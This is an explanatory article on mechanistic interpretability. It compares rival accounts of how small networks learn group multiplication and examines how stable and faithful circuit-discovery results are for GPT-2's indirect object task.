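Two teams trained small networks of the same design to multiply group elements, then published different algorithms for how the networks did it. The case should have been easy, because the task has an exact mathematical description and researchers can test the network on every possible input. A third team later found that both accounts described individual neurons correctly, but neither fully explained how the neurons work together.

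### Groups, cosets and representations

The networks learned to multiply the elements of a *group*, a set with a rule for combining any two elements to get an element of the set. Combining any element with the identity, e, leaves that element unchanged. Every element has an inverse that combines with it to give e, and (ab)c always equals a(bc).

The group S₃ consists of the six ways to rearrange three objects. Its elements are the identity e, the swaps (12), (13) and (23), and the cycles (123) and (132). The cycle (123) sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1. The product ab means "do b first, then a". The order matters, since (12)(13) is (132) but (13)(12) is (123).

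A *subgroup* is a smaller group inside a group. For example, {e, (12)} contains the two rearrangements that leave 3 in place. Multiplying both of its members by the same element gives a *coset*, which is a left coset if that element goes on the left and a right coset if it goes on the right. Each kind divides S₃ into three pairs:

| Left coset | Effect | Right coset | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| {e, (12)} | sends 3 to 3 | {e, (12)} | sends 3 to 3 |
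| {(13), (123)} | sends 3 to 1 | {(13), (132)} | sends 1 to 3 |
| {(23), (132)} | sends 3 to 2 | {(23), (123)} | sends 2 to 3 |

A *representation* ρ assigns a matrix to each group element so that multiplying the matrices matches multiplying the elements: ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). It is *irreducible* if it does not split into smaller representations. S₃ has three irreducible representations. One assigns 1 to every element. Another, the sign, assigns −1 to the swaps and 1 to the rest. The third treats the three objects as the corners of an equilateral triangle centred on the origin, and assigns each swap a 2 × 2 matrix that reflects the triangle and each cycle one that rotates it.

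### Multiplying matrices

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks on seven groups. They studied one network in detail, which had learned to multiply elements of S₅, the group of 120 rearrangements of five objects. The network takes two elements, a and b, passes them through a layer of 128 neurons, and scores each of the 120 possible answers.

The team proposed that the network converts a and b into matrices, multiplies the matrices, and scores each answer c with a trace, which is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries:

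score(c) = tr(ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹)) = tr ρ(abc⁻¹)

The trace is largest for the identity, so c scores highest when abc⁻¹ is the identity, which means c = ab. With the 2 × 2 matrices of S₃, the trace is 2 for the identity, 0 for a swap and −1 for a 3-cycle. If a is (12) and b is (13), the correct answer, (132), scores 2. The three swaps score 0, and e and (123) score −1.

The formula also covers an earlier finding that networks trained to add numbers modulo 113, as if on a clock with 113 hours, used sines and cosines. Chughtai and colleagues showed that this method is the same algorithm with rotation matrices.

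They gave four kinds of evidence from the S₅ network:

- **Outputs.** The scores correlated with the traces of two of the group's seven irreducible representations, the sign (0.51) and a 4 × 4 representation called the standard one (0.77). These two sets of traces explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the scores.
- **Weights.** The weights that read the inputs could have varied in 120 independent directions, but used only the 17 that belong to these two representations. The same directions explained 94 per cent of the variance in the output weights.
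- **Neurons.** Seven neurons handled only the sign, 119 handled only the standard representation, and two were never active. With a change of coordinates, the team could recover the standard matrix of ab from the neurons almost exactly.
- **Ablation.** The network's loss, which is high when it gives the right answer a low probability, was about 0.000002. Removing the part of the neurons' activity that encoded the standard matrix of ab raised it to 7.55, worse than the 4.79 expected from giving all the answers equal probability. Removing the parts that encoded a and b separately made no difference.

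The account did not fully explain how the neurons multiply two matrices. Each neuron adds a number that depends on a to a number that depends on b, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. It is not obvious how such neurons could multiply matrices, and the team worked out the calculation only for the sign representation, where each matrix is a single number. In the neurons for the standard representation, the matrix of ab explained only 11 per cent of the variance.

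### Sorting by cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) copied this design and trained 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on S₆, the rearrangements of six objects. They openly challenged the earlier paper, and they thank Nanda, who co-wrote it, for telling them to "not hold back for fear of offending [him]".

At first they saw the same concentration on a few representations. Then they plotted a histogram of the values one neuron received from one of its inputs and found only a few distinct values, one for each coset of a subgroup. Almost every neuron they checked had a similar pattern.

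A made-up neuron for S₃ shows how such a pattern can help. It receives a number L that depends on which object a sends to 3, and a number R that depends on where b sends 3. L is therefore constant on the right cosets of {e, (12)}, and R on the left cosets. The table gives L + R:

| | b sends 3 to 1 (R = −1) | b sends 3 to 2 (R = 0) | b sends 3 to 3 (R = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a sends 1 to 3 (L = 1) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
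| a sends 2 to 3 (L = 0) | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| a sends 3 to 3 (L = −1) | −2 | −1 | 0 |

The sum is zero exactly when ab sends 3 to 3, either because a returns 3 to its place after b moves it or because neither moves it. In both cases, ab is e or (12). The neuron is active only when the sum is positive, so the network can lower the scores of e and (12) whenever it is active. A second neuron with the signs reversed is active when the sum is negative. Other neurons do the same for the other statements of the form "ab sends i to j", of which there are nine for S₃ and 25 for S₅. The right answer is the only one that no active neuron rules out.

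To test this on real networks, Stander and colleagues divided the variation in each neuron's input within cosets by its overall variation, and searched all 156 subgroups of S₅ for the best match. In the median network, this ratio was below 0.00001 for about four fifths of the neurons. Removing every neuron without a coset pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks and reduced it to 99 and 98 per cent in the other two.

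### Why the evidence fits both accounts

Stander and colleagues argued that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication also fits an algorithm that uses cosets. In S₃, for example, the trace of a permutation's 2 × 2 matrix is the number of objects the permutation leaves in place, minus one. The trace score for an answer c therefore depends only on how many objects ab and c send to the same place. A network could count these matches coset by coset and get the same scores without multiplying any matrices.

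Finding the matrix of ab in the neurons also doesn't show which algorithm the network uses. The answers to the nine questions "does ab send i to j?" fill a 3 × 3 table, and a fixed linear formula turns this table into the 2 × 2 matrix. Anyone who looks for the matrix in a network that answers these questions will therefore find it, and removing it will damage the network whichever algorithm it uses.

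Even a single neuron can fit both descriptions. The values 1, 0 and −1 in the example could be the positions of a triangle's three corners along some line. The 2 × 2 matrices move the corners, so L is also a weighted sum of the entries of ρ(a). A researcher who compares the neuron's weights with representations will find the 2 × 2 representation, and one who plots its values will find three cosets.

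However, the two descriptions are not equivalent. The trace is a sum of matrix entries, but it is not constant on cosets, since it is 2 for e and 0 for (12), which belong to the same coset. Conversely, a pattern that is constant on cosets may mix several representations.

Stander and colleagues used this difference to argue against the matrix account. The neurons for one subgroup of S₅ concentrated on one of two representations, depending on the training run, but behaved the same way. Under the matrix account, these would be different circuits. The output weights of neurons that responded to the same coset also had an average correlation of 0.81, compared with −0.002 for neurons for closely related subgroups. Apart from the sign of a permutation, the team found no evidence that the networks looked up matrices or multiplied them.

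However, they could not explain why a neuron usually learns one representation when the cosets often allow several. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) addresses the related theoretical question of which patterns networks learn on finite groups in general.

### Causal tests and a control

Stander and colleagues also tested the coset account by altering their trained networks. If L and R have to cancel, for instance, reversing the sign of one should ruin the network's performance, while reversing both should do no harm. If only the distance from zero matters, a neuron that outputs the absolute value of its input should work better than one that ignores negative inputs. All these predictions held, and the team argued that the matrix account did not predict the absolute-value result.

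Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, repeated the tests on networks trained to add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups except the identity alone and the whole group, so the networks cannot use the coset algorithm. These are the average accuracies:

| Change to the network | S₅ | Addition modulo 53 |
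|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the weights for the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Use absolute values | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with an average of 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Every change had the same kind of effect on both sets of networks. Using absolute values also reduced the loss in both. Wu and colleagues explain this by writing a neuron's output for an input x as half of x plus half of the absolute value of x. The half-of-x terms cancel across the neurons, so only the absolute values contribute. The tests could have refuted the coset account, but the fact that it passed is only weak evidence for it.

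The control may be less clean than it looks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that networks trained on modular addition use "approximate cosets", which play the same role as exact ones. If so, the control networks may have been using an algorithm related to the coset algorithm, which would make it less surprising that they reacted in the same way.

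### How the neurons combine

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅, and the neurons in all of them fitted both earlier descriptions. The two accounts therefore differed mainly because the teams had analysed the neurons differently, not because they had trained different kinds of network.

Neither account gave a precise relationship between neurons. The coset account did not specify the values of L and R, and a bad choice could make them cancel for wrong answers too. It also left the output weights largely unspecified. The matrix account did not explain how the neurons combine a and b.

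The new explanation combines what the two earlier teams had seen. It uses what the team calls a *ρ-set*, a set of vectors that the matrices of a representation ρ only rearrange. The corners of the triangle are a ρ-set for S₃. For the standard representation of S₅, the smallest ρ-set is five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Wu and colleagues prove that if a neuron's input is both concentrated on one representation and constant on cosets, it must come from a ρ-set.

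In its simplest form, the circuit has one neuron for each ordered pair of vectors p and q in the set, including pairs in which p and q are the same. Together the neurons give each answer this score:

score(c) = −Σ (p · ρ(c)q) × max(0, p · ρ(a)v − v · ρ(b)q)

The sum runs over all the pairs. The vector v is the same for every neuron and turns each vector in the set into a single number, much as the triangle's corners became 1, 0 and −1. If ab sends q to p, the two terms inside the brackets cancel and the neuron is inactive. When the neuron is active, it most strongly penalizes answers that send q to p.

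For S₃, this takes nine neurons. The neuron in the earlier table is the one for which p and q are both corner 3. If a and b are both the identity, the scores are as follows:

| Answer | Score from the nine neurons | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| e (correct) | 2 | 2 |
| (12) | 0.5 | 0 |
| (23) | 0.5 | 0 |
| (13) | −1 | 0 |
| (123) | −1 | −1 |
| (132) | −1 | −1 |

The scores correlate with the traces at 0.89, although no neuron computes a trace. Someone who compared the outputs only with traces could easily conclude that the network was using traces.

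Changing a and b only reorders the terms in the sum, so the right answer's margin is 1.5 for all 36 pairs of inputs. This requires a neuron for every pair of vectors and the same v throughout.

The explanation also accounts for a result that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. When they trained 50 networks on S₅ from different random starts, the networks learned the standard representation much more often than another 4 × 4 representation, although the other one performs better for the same total size of weights. The smallest ρ-set has five vectors for the standard representation and ten for the other. A complete circuit therefore needs 25 neurons for the standard representation and 100 of the network's 128 for the other.

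Wu and colleagues report that the size of the smallest ρ-set predicts the whole order of popularity. But some of the 50 networks learned a 5 × 5 representation whose smallest ρ-set has 12 vectors. By the same rule, a complete circuit for it would need 144 neurons, more than each network has, so these networks must have used an incomplete circuit or some other method.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

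Wu and colleagues tested the accounts by trying to prove how accurate a network is. Their program takes a network and a proposed explanation of it, and works in four steps:

1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It calculates the smallest margin by which the idealised network's right answers beat its wrong ones.
3. For each pair of inputs, it calculates a limit on how much the differences between the real network's scores could depart from the ideal.
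4. It counts the pairs for which the margin is larger than this limit.

The real network must be right on every pair counted in the last step, so the fraction of all pairs that were counted is a guaranteed minimum accuracy. A false explanation cannot inflate this minimum, because the program checks the real weights. Such an explanation produces an idealised network that is too far from the real one to guarantee anything.

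The alternative is brute force, which means running the network on all 14,400 pairs of inputs. For a group with n elements and a network with m neurons, the work grows in proportion to mn³. With ρ-sets it grows in proportion to mn², partly because one pair of inputs is enough to find the margin. These are the averages for the 100 networks:

| Method | Guaranteed accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
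| Cosets | 0% | not given |
| ρ-sets, all 100 networks | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| ρ-sets, the 55 networks that fit the explanation | 91.7% | not given separately |

Although the guarantee averaged 50.4 per cent, most networks got one close to either 100 per cent or zero. Judging by the averages, the 45 networks that did not fit the explanation got a guarantee of about zero, even though they also answered every question correctly. Some of them used different versions of v in different neurons. These had higher losses and larger weights, which suggests that training had settled on a poor solution. Others lacked neurons for some pairs of vectors. Wu and colleagues say they do not fully understand either kind. The explanation did not cover 48 per cent of the networks they trained on S₄, the rearrangements of four objects, or 78 per cent of those trained on A₅, the 60 even rearrangements of five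 objects.

The failures are useful because the team found them only when the proofs did not work. These networks had all passed the tests for representations and cosets in individual neurons, so the team could not have learned from those tests that anything was missing.

The zero for cosets is weaker evidence. Wu and colleagues wrote the coset version of the program themselves and made worst-case assumptions wherever the account left something open, some of which they acknowledge may have been too strict. They built no such program for the matrix account. Turning a verbal explanation into a proof still requires human judgement, and Wu and colleagues made those judgements while proposing a rival explanation.

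The time saving also doesn't account for the time spent finding the explanation. The team found the ρ-sets with an automated procedure, which they ran several times for each network, keeping the result with the best guarantee. For anyone who only wanted to know the accuracy of such a small network, brute force would be better. A proof of this kind would be much more valuable for larger networks, whose inputs can't all be tried, but it would require an explanation that fits the whole network closely.

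### A proposal to make interpretability auditable

In June 2026, *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* opened with this dispute as an example of why the field needs a standard way to check its findings. It describes the first two accounts as partly correct but impossible to compare because their methods differed. However, Wu and colleagues did compare them directly, and showed that the two accounts' findings about single neurons were compatible. The problem was that both accounts were incomplete, and both had passed peer review.

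The proposal would add continuous review to ordinary peer review, in three parts:

- **A shared platform.** Researchers would post experiments and code, including failed replications, partial results and small corrections that would not make a paper. Others could question a single plot or metric at any time, or take over unfinished work. Readers could choose to see only comments from verified experts.
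- **Guidelines.** Anyone could propose a rule, such as always running a certain test, on a page where others argue for or against it with evidence from the platform. Professional auditors could then draw on the rules that survive.
- **Links between claims.** Each claim would be linked to the evidence and assumptions behind it. If an assumption turned out to be false, the system would mark the claim as doubtful and alert its followers. AI agents would help to trace the links, rerun code and estimate how certain each claim is, and people would check their work.

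In an invented example of an audit, a hospital's language model flags possible heart attacks from short descriptions of patients. Researchers say they have used activation patching to find the components responsible. The auditors record the exact model, code and random seeds. They read the original and altered descriptions and check that the alterations reduce accuracy without making the text unnatural. Then they repeat the main experiments on new prompts and get similar results.

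The auditors find a problem with the metric, which measured only the probability of the label "urgent". When they compare the scores for "urgent" and "not urgent", several of the supposedly important components have no effect or the opposite effect. The auditors reject the claim, and the researchers have to repeat the study with a better metric.

The proposal's general guidelines might not have settled the dispute over groups. Both teams had trained many networks and used ablation, and Stander and colleagues had also run causal tests. The weaknesses became clear only when Wu and colleagues repeated the causal tests on networks that could not use cosets and tried to prove accuracy. A platform for small results like these repeated tests might have made them known sooner, but somebody would still have had to think of them. Researchers also cannot use a checklist to choose between explanations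 that meet the same criteria.

The proposal includes a simple automated checker that uses a language model to mark a written explanation against ten criteria. A toy example met eight. It lacked results from several random starts and any discussion of whether a different choice of components would have worked equally well. The checker assesses only the text, so it would not detect a test that the researchers described well but carried out badly.

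The proposal doesn't estimate how much money or time it would require, but it does discuss who would provide them. Reviewing takes time and computing power and brings little prestige, while researchers are under pressure to publish new work. The suggested remedies are public portfolios of reviews and formal credit for small contributions. The platform has no users yet, and exhaustive testing of the largest models could be too expensive.

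Stander and colleagues needed about eight hours to train each S₅ network and 100 hours to train each S₆ network, even though the networks had only one layer of neurons. Training all 228 networks one after another would have taken about 11,000 hours, although a single graphics card could train several at once.

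## The indirect object circuit under thousands of analysis settings

The teams that studied group multiplication analysed their networks in different ways, but interpreters can also reach conflicting conclusions by running one tool on one network with different settings. Researchers have studied this most closely in GPT-2 Small with one kind of sentence, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, who receives the drink. John is the subject, and his name has already appeared twice.

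Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, tested the model on 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates. It gave the indirect object a higher probability than the subject in 99.3 per cent of them. The team measured the gap between the two names with the *logit difference*. A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities. The correct name's logit was 3.56 higher on average, and a gap of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

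### A circuit of 26 attention heads

One simple way to solve the task is to find all the names, discard any that appears twice, and output the one left. Wang and colleagues concluded that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads do something like this. They worked backwards from the output using path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only the signal along a chosen route between components.

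| Type of head | Number | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token, induction and previous token heads | 9 | Detect that "John" has appeared before, and where |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | 4 | Make the name movers attend less to "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | Copy the name they attend to, usually "Mary", to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
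| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over if the name movers are ablated |

Under this account, the model identifies the subject by looking for a repeated name, so repeating "Mary" should cause errors. The team confirmed this prediction by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day". The model then ranked the wrong name higher 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent when the extra sentence was about John.

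Even so, the list of heads depended on what the team chose to remove. They discovered the backup heads only because they ablated all three name movers at once and the logit difference fell by just 5 per cent. Whether these eight heads belong in the circuit depends on whether it should include everything the model could use or only what it normally uses. Later work on the task has looked for meaningful directions inside the heads. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5 sorts the heads into three groups instead of seven.

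### Measuring faithfulness

A circuit is *faithful* if it behaves like the whole model when everything outside it is ablated. Wang and colleagues replaced the activations of the heads outside the circuit with their averages over sentences that mention three different people, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". This removes information about which name appears twice but keeps what all the sentences share, such as the fact that a name comes next. The logit difference fell by 0.46, to 87 per cent of the whole model's value.

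A smaller circuit did better, with a logit difference within 0.1 of the whole model's. It had no backup or negative heads and fewer of the heads that detect the repeated name. Judged on faithfulness alone, a circuit that leaves out half of the 26 heads would therefore be better. The team also required *completeness*, meaning that the circuit and the model should react alike when the same heads are removed from both. The 26-head circuit met this requirement when the team removed heads at random or one type at a time. But when they searched for the most damaging combinations, they found some that made the circuit and the model differ by as much as 3.09, nearly the model's entire logit difference.

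Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined how much the 87 per cent figure depended on the test. Besides the size of the units and the replacement values, an interpreter must choose whether to ablate components or the connections between them, and at which token positions. The interpreter also chooses whether to damage a normal run or repair an altered one, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same set of choices.

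They then varied the test of the indirect object circuit:

| Change to the test | Measured faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections outside the circuit instead of heads | Rises to nearly 150% |
| Use activations from one other sentence instead of an average | Falls |
| Ablate at every token position | Falls |
| Calculate a percentage for each sentence before averaging | Rises |
| Average over more three-name sentences | Rises |

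A score above 100 per cent means the circuit prefers the right name more strongly than the whole model does. The score of nearly 150 per cent is awkward because Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections, and ablating connections tests that description most closely.

Scores also varied greatly between sentences. According to the LessWrong version of *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, some were over 10,000 per cent. Scores this high can occur when the whole model rates the two names almost equally likely, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. But the less extreme scores were widely spread too, so a circuit can match the model on average while matching it poorly on many individual sentences.

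Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation method partly determines what task the circuit has to perform. Replacing activations with zeros also removes the information that a name should come next, so a faithful circuit has to include the parts that compute this. Replacing them with averages from similar sentences preserves that information, so the circuit only has to select between the names.

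This explains why Conmy and colleagues' algorithm did so poorly on compiled networks when it used contrasting inputs. In one network, a connection they counted as part of the correct circuit carried only the positions of the tokens. These are the same for every input, so swapping in values from another input changed nothing, and the algorithm removed the connection. When Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuit with the same kind of ablation the algorithms used, all three algorithms they tried recovered it perfectly.

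In the LessWrong comments, a reader argued that a clear enough question has one correct type of ablation, and an author of the paper agreed. On this view, two interpreters who use different ablations may both be right, because they are answering different questions. They disagree only if each presents their circuit as *the* mechanism for the task.

### One task analysed 15,840 times

Circuits are sometimes proposed as evidence for regulators. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires companies to document the general logic of high-risk AI systems. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether two competent analysts using the same software on the same model would file the same account. He used a *multiverse analysis*, running one analysis under every defensible combination of settings and reporting all the results.

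Mahale studied GPT-2 Small on the indirect object task, and registered his plan before the main run. He varied seven parts of the analysis: the circuit discovery method, the ablation, the altered sentences used in the ablation, the metric, the cut-off that determines a circuit's size, the wording of the prompts, and the random sample of prompts. Every option came from published code. The plan had 18,480 combinations, but one of the seven discovery methods crashed every time, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the cut-off, so the results come from the remaining 7,561.

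A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short claim. The claim says whether the circuit is mainly in the early, middle or late layers, and whether it is sparse, moderate or distributed, depending on how many components it touches. This gives nine possible claims. The *flip rate* is the probability that two analyses chosen at random lead to different claims:

F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / N(N − 1)

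Here N is the number of analyses, n is the number that lead to a particular claim, and the sum runs over all the claims. If six of ten analyses lead to "early" and four lead to "late", the flip rate is 1 − (30 + 12)/90, or 53 per cent.

Mahale's flip rate was 73.2 per cent. The maximum for nine claims is about 89 per cent, which occurs when all nine are equally common. The most common claim came from 41.1 per cent of the analyses, short of the 80 per cent required by his loosest standard for filing a claim. The circuits also had little in common. The median pair had a Jaccard overlap of 4 per cent, compared with about 0.3 per cent for random circuits of the median size, 200 connections.

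The claims also differed on which layers mattered most. Early layers ranked first in 47.9 per cent of analyses, late layers in 43.6 per cent and middle layers in 8.5 per cent. Even when the claims are limited to layers, the flip rate is 57.3 per cent.

Mahale then calculated what would happen if all analysts agreed on one setting and continued to differ on the rest:

| Setting that everyone shares | Options | Flip rate |
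|---|---|---|
| None | – | 73.2% |
| Metric | 4 | 59.4% |
| Type of ablation | 7 | 70.1% |
| Discovery method | 6 | 70.2% |
| Size cut-off | 3 | 70.7% |
| Altered sentences | 4 | 70.9% |
| Wording of the prompts | 2 | 72.3% |
| Random sample of prompts | 5 | 73.1% |

Agreeing on any one setting would not solve the problem, but agreeing on two together might help more than the table suggests. Ablation and altered sentences together accounted for 79 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of circuit size, and size affected the claims more than any single setting did.

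### Very large and very small circuits

When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, the flip rate fell from 73 to 27 per cent. Random circuits of the same sizes had a flip rate of 42 per cent, so the discovered circuits were more stable than random ones, although they had seemed less stable when he pooled all the sizes.

His published counts suggest that much of the conflict between "early" and "late" claims comes from differences in circuit size. Of the 7,561 circuits, 2,492 had 10 connections and 2,067 had 10,000 connections, which is nearly a third of those in the network. Every circuit with 5,000 or 10,000 connections led to the same claim, which, judging from the totals, must have been "early layers, distributed". These circuits supplied about three quarters of the claims for early layers, while circuits in the sparse class supplied about two thirds of the claims for late layers.

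For the largest circuits, the claim may also reflect the program that writes the claims more than the network. Random circuits with 1,000 or more connections touch every component, and they always led to a single claim too. But size does not explain everything, since the flip rate was still 45 per cent among the circuits with 10 connections.

Another problem is that the program names only one part of the network. In Wang and colleagues' account, the heads that detect the repeated name pass information to heads in layers 7 and 8, which steer the name movers in layers 9 and 10. If one circuit captures the detection and another captures the copying, the resulting "early" and "late" claims could both be partly true. Mahale tested other boundaries between the size classes, and the flip rate stayed between 70 and 77 per cent, but every test used the same basic form of claim.

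### Whether a careful analyst would defend every setting

Mahale took every option from published code, which kept him from inventing unreasonable ones, but developers also include options so that people can compare them. For example, the software he used, by Miller and colleagues, can replace activations with zeros, although they describe averages and values from other sentences as more principled. Even when every option is reasonable alone, some of the combinations may be ones that nobody has recommended.

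A more specific reason for doubt is that the smallest circuits did about as well as guessing. The task is to choose between two names, and average accuracy ranged from 51 per cent for the smallest circuits to 95 per cent for larger ones. A careful analyst would probably check whether a circuit could do the task before accepting it as an explanation.

Such circuits may have survived because of how the metrics work. *Sufficiency* measures how well the circuit does the task alone, and 78 per cent of the analyses that used it failed to produce a usable circuit. *Comprehensiveness* measures how much worse the model does when the circuit is removed, and only 13 of the 3,960 analyses that used it failed. Removing ten important connections may ruin the model's answer even if those ten could not produce it alone. Because of the difference in failure rates, comprehensiveness accounts for 52 per cent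 of the usable analyses instead of the planned 25 per cent.

Rejecting circuits that cannot do the task might lower the flip rate considerably, because the largest circuits all led to the same claim. But analysts would then be agreeing on a circuit that contains much of the network and explains little.

The flip rate of 73.2 per cent therefore describes this set of options, not how often two experienced researchers would disagree. They might agree more often, because they would reject some settings, or less often, because Mahale's software lacks some defensible methods. His results cover one model and one task. When he published them, he had planned a smaller study of Pythia-160M but had not run it.

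### Different circuits that do the same work

Two circuits can share few connections and still perform the same function. High overlap can also mislead. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), circuits from two discovery methods both shared many components with circuits that earlier researchers had found, but one method's circuits were less faithful than the other's. The paper therefore recommends comparing circuits by faithfulness rather than overlap.

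*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence against reading too much into low overlap. The study tested five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on a simple copying task. The model reads five random words, a target word, ten other words, and the first five words again. It should then repeat the target.

The team kept the task and method the same but drew the words from four frequency bands and from a mixture of all four. Taking three fresh samples for each gave 75 circuits. The circuits for different bands had different connections, and those for rarer words were larger, which would naturally have suggested that the models copy rare and common words in different ways.

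But the team found no reliable evidence for that conclusion when they tested each circuit on the other bands. Connections found with only one band also helped with words from the others. In the four larger models, the connections that most bands shared alone recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands left the copying intact.

To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small networks to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, either copying a word from the prompt or answering from memory. Ablation had already shown that six of these networks used different components for the two rules, and the tests found that the circuits differed in both structure and function.

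Mahale thinks the strongest objection to his study is that its circuits might be interchangeable. The different claims would then only show which of several equivalent circuits each analysis happened to find. He checked whether pairs of circuits got the same sentences right and wrong. They agreed on 60 per cent of sentences, barely more than expected by chance (Cohen's kappa was 0.015), and he concludes that the circuits are functionally unrelated.

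A kappa near zero is weaker evidence of different mechanisms than it seems. The smallest circuits performed close to chance, so the answers of any two would be nearly unrelated even if both circuits contained parts of the same mechanism. The most accurate circuits were right about 95 per cent of the time, so any two of them would agree on about 90 per cent of sentences by chance. Kappa then depends almost entirely on whether their few errors coincide, and two circuits could choose the right name in the same way but fail on different sentences.

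The two studies also differ in ways that could explain their results:

- **What changed.** Makou and colleagues changed only the words in the prompts. Mahale also changed the ablation and the metric, which can change what a circuit has to do.
- **How well the circuits worked.** Makou and colleagues chose cut-offs that balanced size against faithfulness. Mahale's rule let through circuits that could not do the task.
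- **How the circuits were found.** Makou and colleagues used ACDC, which checks the output after each cut. Mahale used faster methods that estimate the importance of each connection separately, so the selected connections may not join up. In the larger Pythia models, Makou and colleagues found that one such method, EAP-IG, recovered only 2 to 15 per cent of the model's accuracy, compared with 79 to 99 per cent for ACDC circuits of the same size.

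Neither study rules out the other's conclusion. Makou and colleagues did not test whether circuits found with different metrics or ablations are interchangeable, and a copying task may be unusually uniform. A fairer test would take only the circuits from Mahale's study that perform the indirect object task well and check whether they can replace one another.

The choice of method can affect a circuit more than the choice of task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) applied EAP-IG and relevance patching to six tasks and five models. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for EAP-IG circuits for different tasks. Many of the EAP-IG circuits contained the same general-purpose components, and removing another task's circuit did about as much damage as removing the task's own. Interpreters who all use EAP-IG may therefore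 agree because the method tends to select the same components, whatever the task.

Some differences between circuits do reflect the network. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) created variants of the indirect object task, such as one with three people instead of two. They made 21 comparisons between variants across three models. In only three comparisons was each variant's circuit also faithful on the other variant. In 14, only one of the two circuits was, and in four, neither was. Two interpreters who write different prompts may therefore find different circuits that are each correct for their own prompts.

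Rai and colleagues also found that one faithful circuit can combine several mechanisms. A circuit for addition was useless for remembering which object was in which box, and a circuit for the box task was nearly useless for addition. But when the team mixed the two kinds of prompt, they got a single circuit with a faithfulness of 0.92 for addition and 0.70 for the box task, so an interpreter who saw only these scores could mistake two mechanisms for one.

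### When several explanations pass the same tests

Even if all interpreters used the same data and settings, the tests might not single out one explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examined this in networks small enough to list the candidate explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It could do this by checking for "either, but not both", or for "the first without the second, or the second without the first". An interpreter would want to know which method the network uses and which neurons carry out each step.

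The team tried two common strategies. In one, the interpreter finds a circuit and then works out what it does. The team tested the possible circuits and found 85 that gave the right answer every time without the rest of the network. They then looked for ways to assign each neuron a logical operation, such as AND or OR, that matched its activations. They found about 536 ways per circuit on average, or more than 45,000 explanations in total.

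In the other strategy, the interpreter starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network. The team took two algorithms for XOR and searched for neurons that behaved like their intermediate steps. An algorithm passed only if intervening on the neurons changed the output exactly as the same intervention on the algorithm would. Both algorithms passed, and the team found 159 ways to map them onto the network.

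As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

These totals overstate how much is in doubt. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, and a network may contain several copies of a mechanism, as GPT-2 does with its backup name movers. Tests on XOR are also easy to pass, because XOR has only four possible inputs. A language model has to handle far more varied text, which could rule out many explanations. But it also has far more components that could supply new ones, and no one can list all the circuits in a model of that size.

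The example still shows that two interpreters can disagree without either making a mistake by the field's own standards. Repeating the same tests more carefully would not settle their disagreement. Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the explanations to one either. They note that having several explanations may be acceptable if people only want to predict or control the network, since several could serve equally well. It is a problem for anyone who wants to know which algorithm the network uses.

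### Making circuits more stable

Non-uniqueness would remain even with unlimited data. Using too few prompts can also cause instability, but that part is easier to reduce. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured instability in GPT-2 Small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2, using EAP-IG on three tasks, including the indirect object task.

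The team first drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts, allowing prompts to repeat, and found a circuit for each. The average overlap between circuits was 0.56, compared with about 0.8 when they generated new prompts or paraphrased the old ones. This is surprising, since new prompts might seem a bigger change. The overlap may be lower because a dataset drawn with repeats leaves out about a third of the original prompts, so it contains less information.

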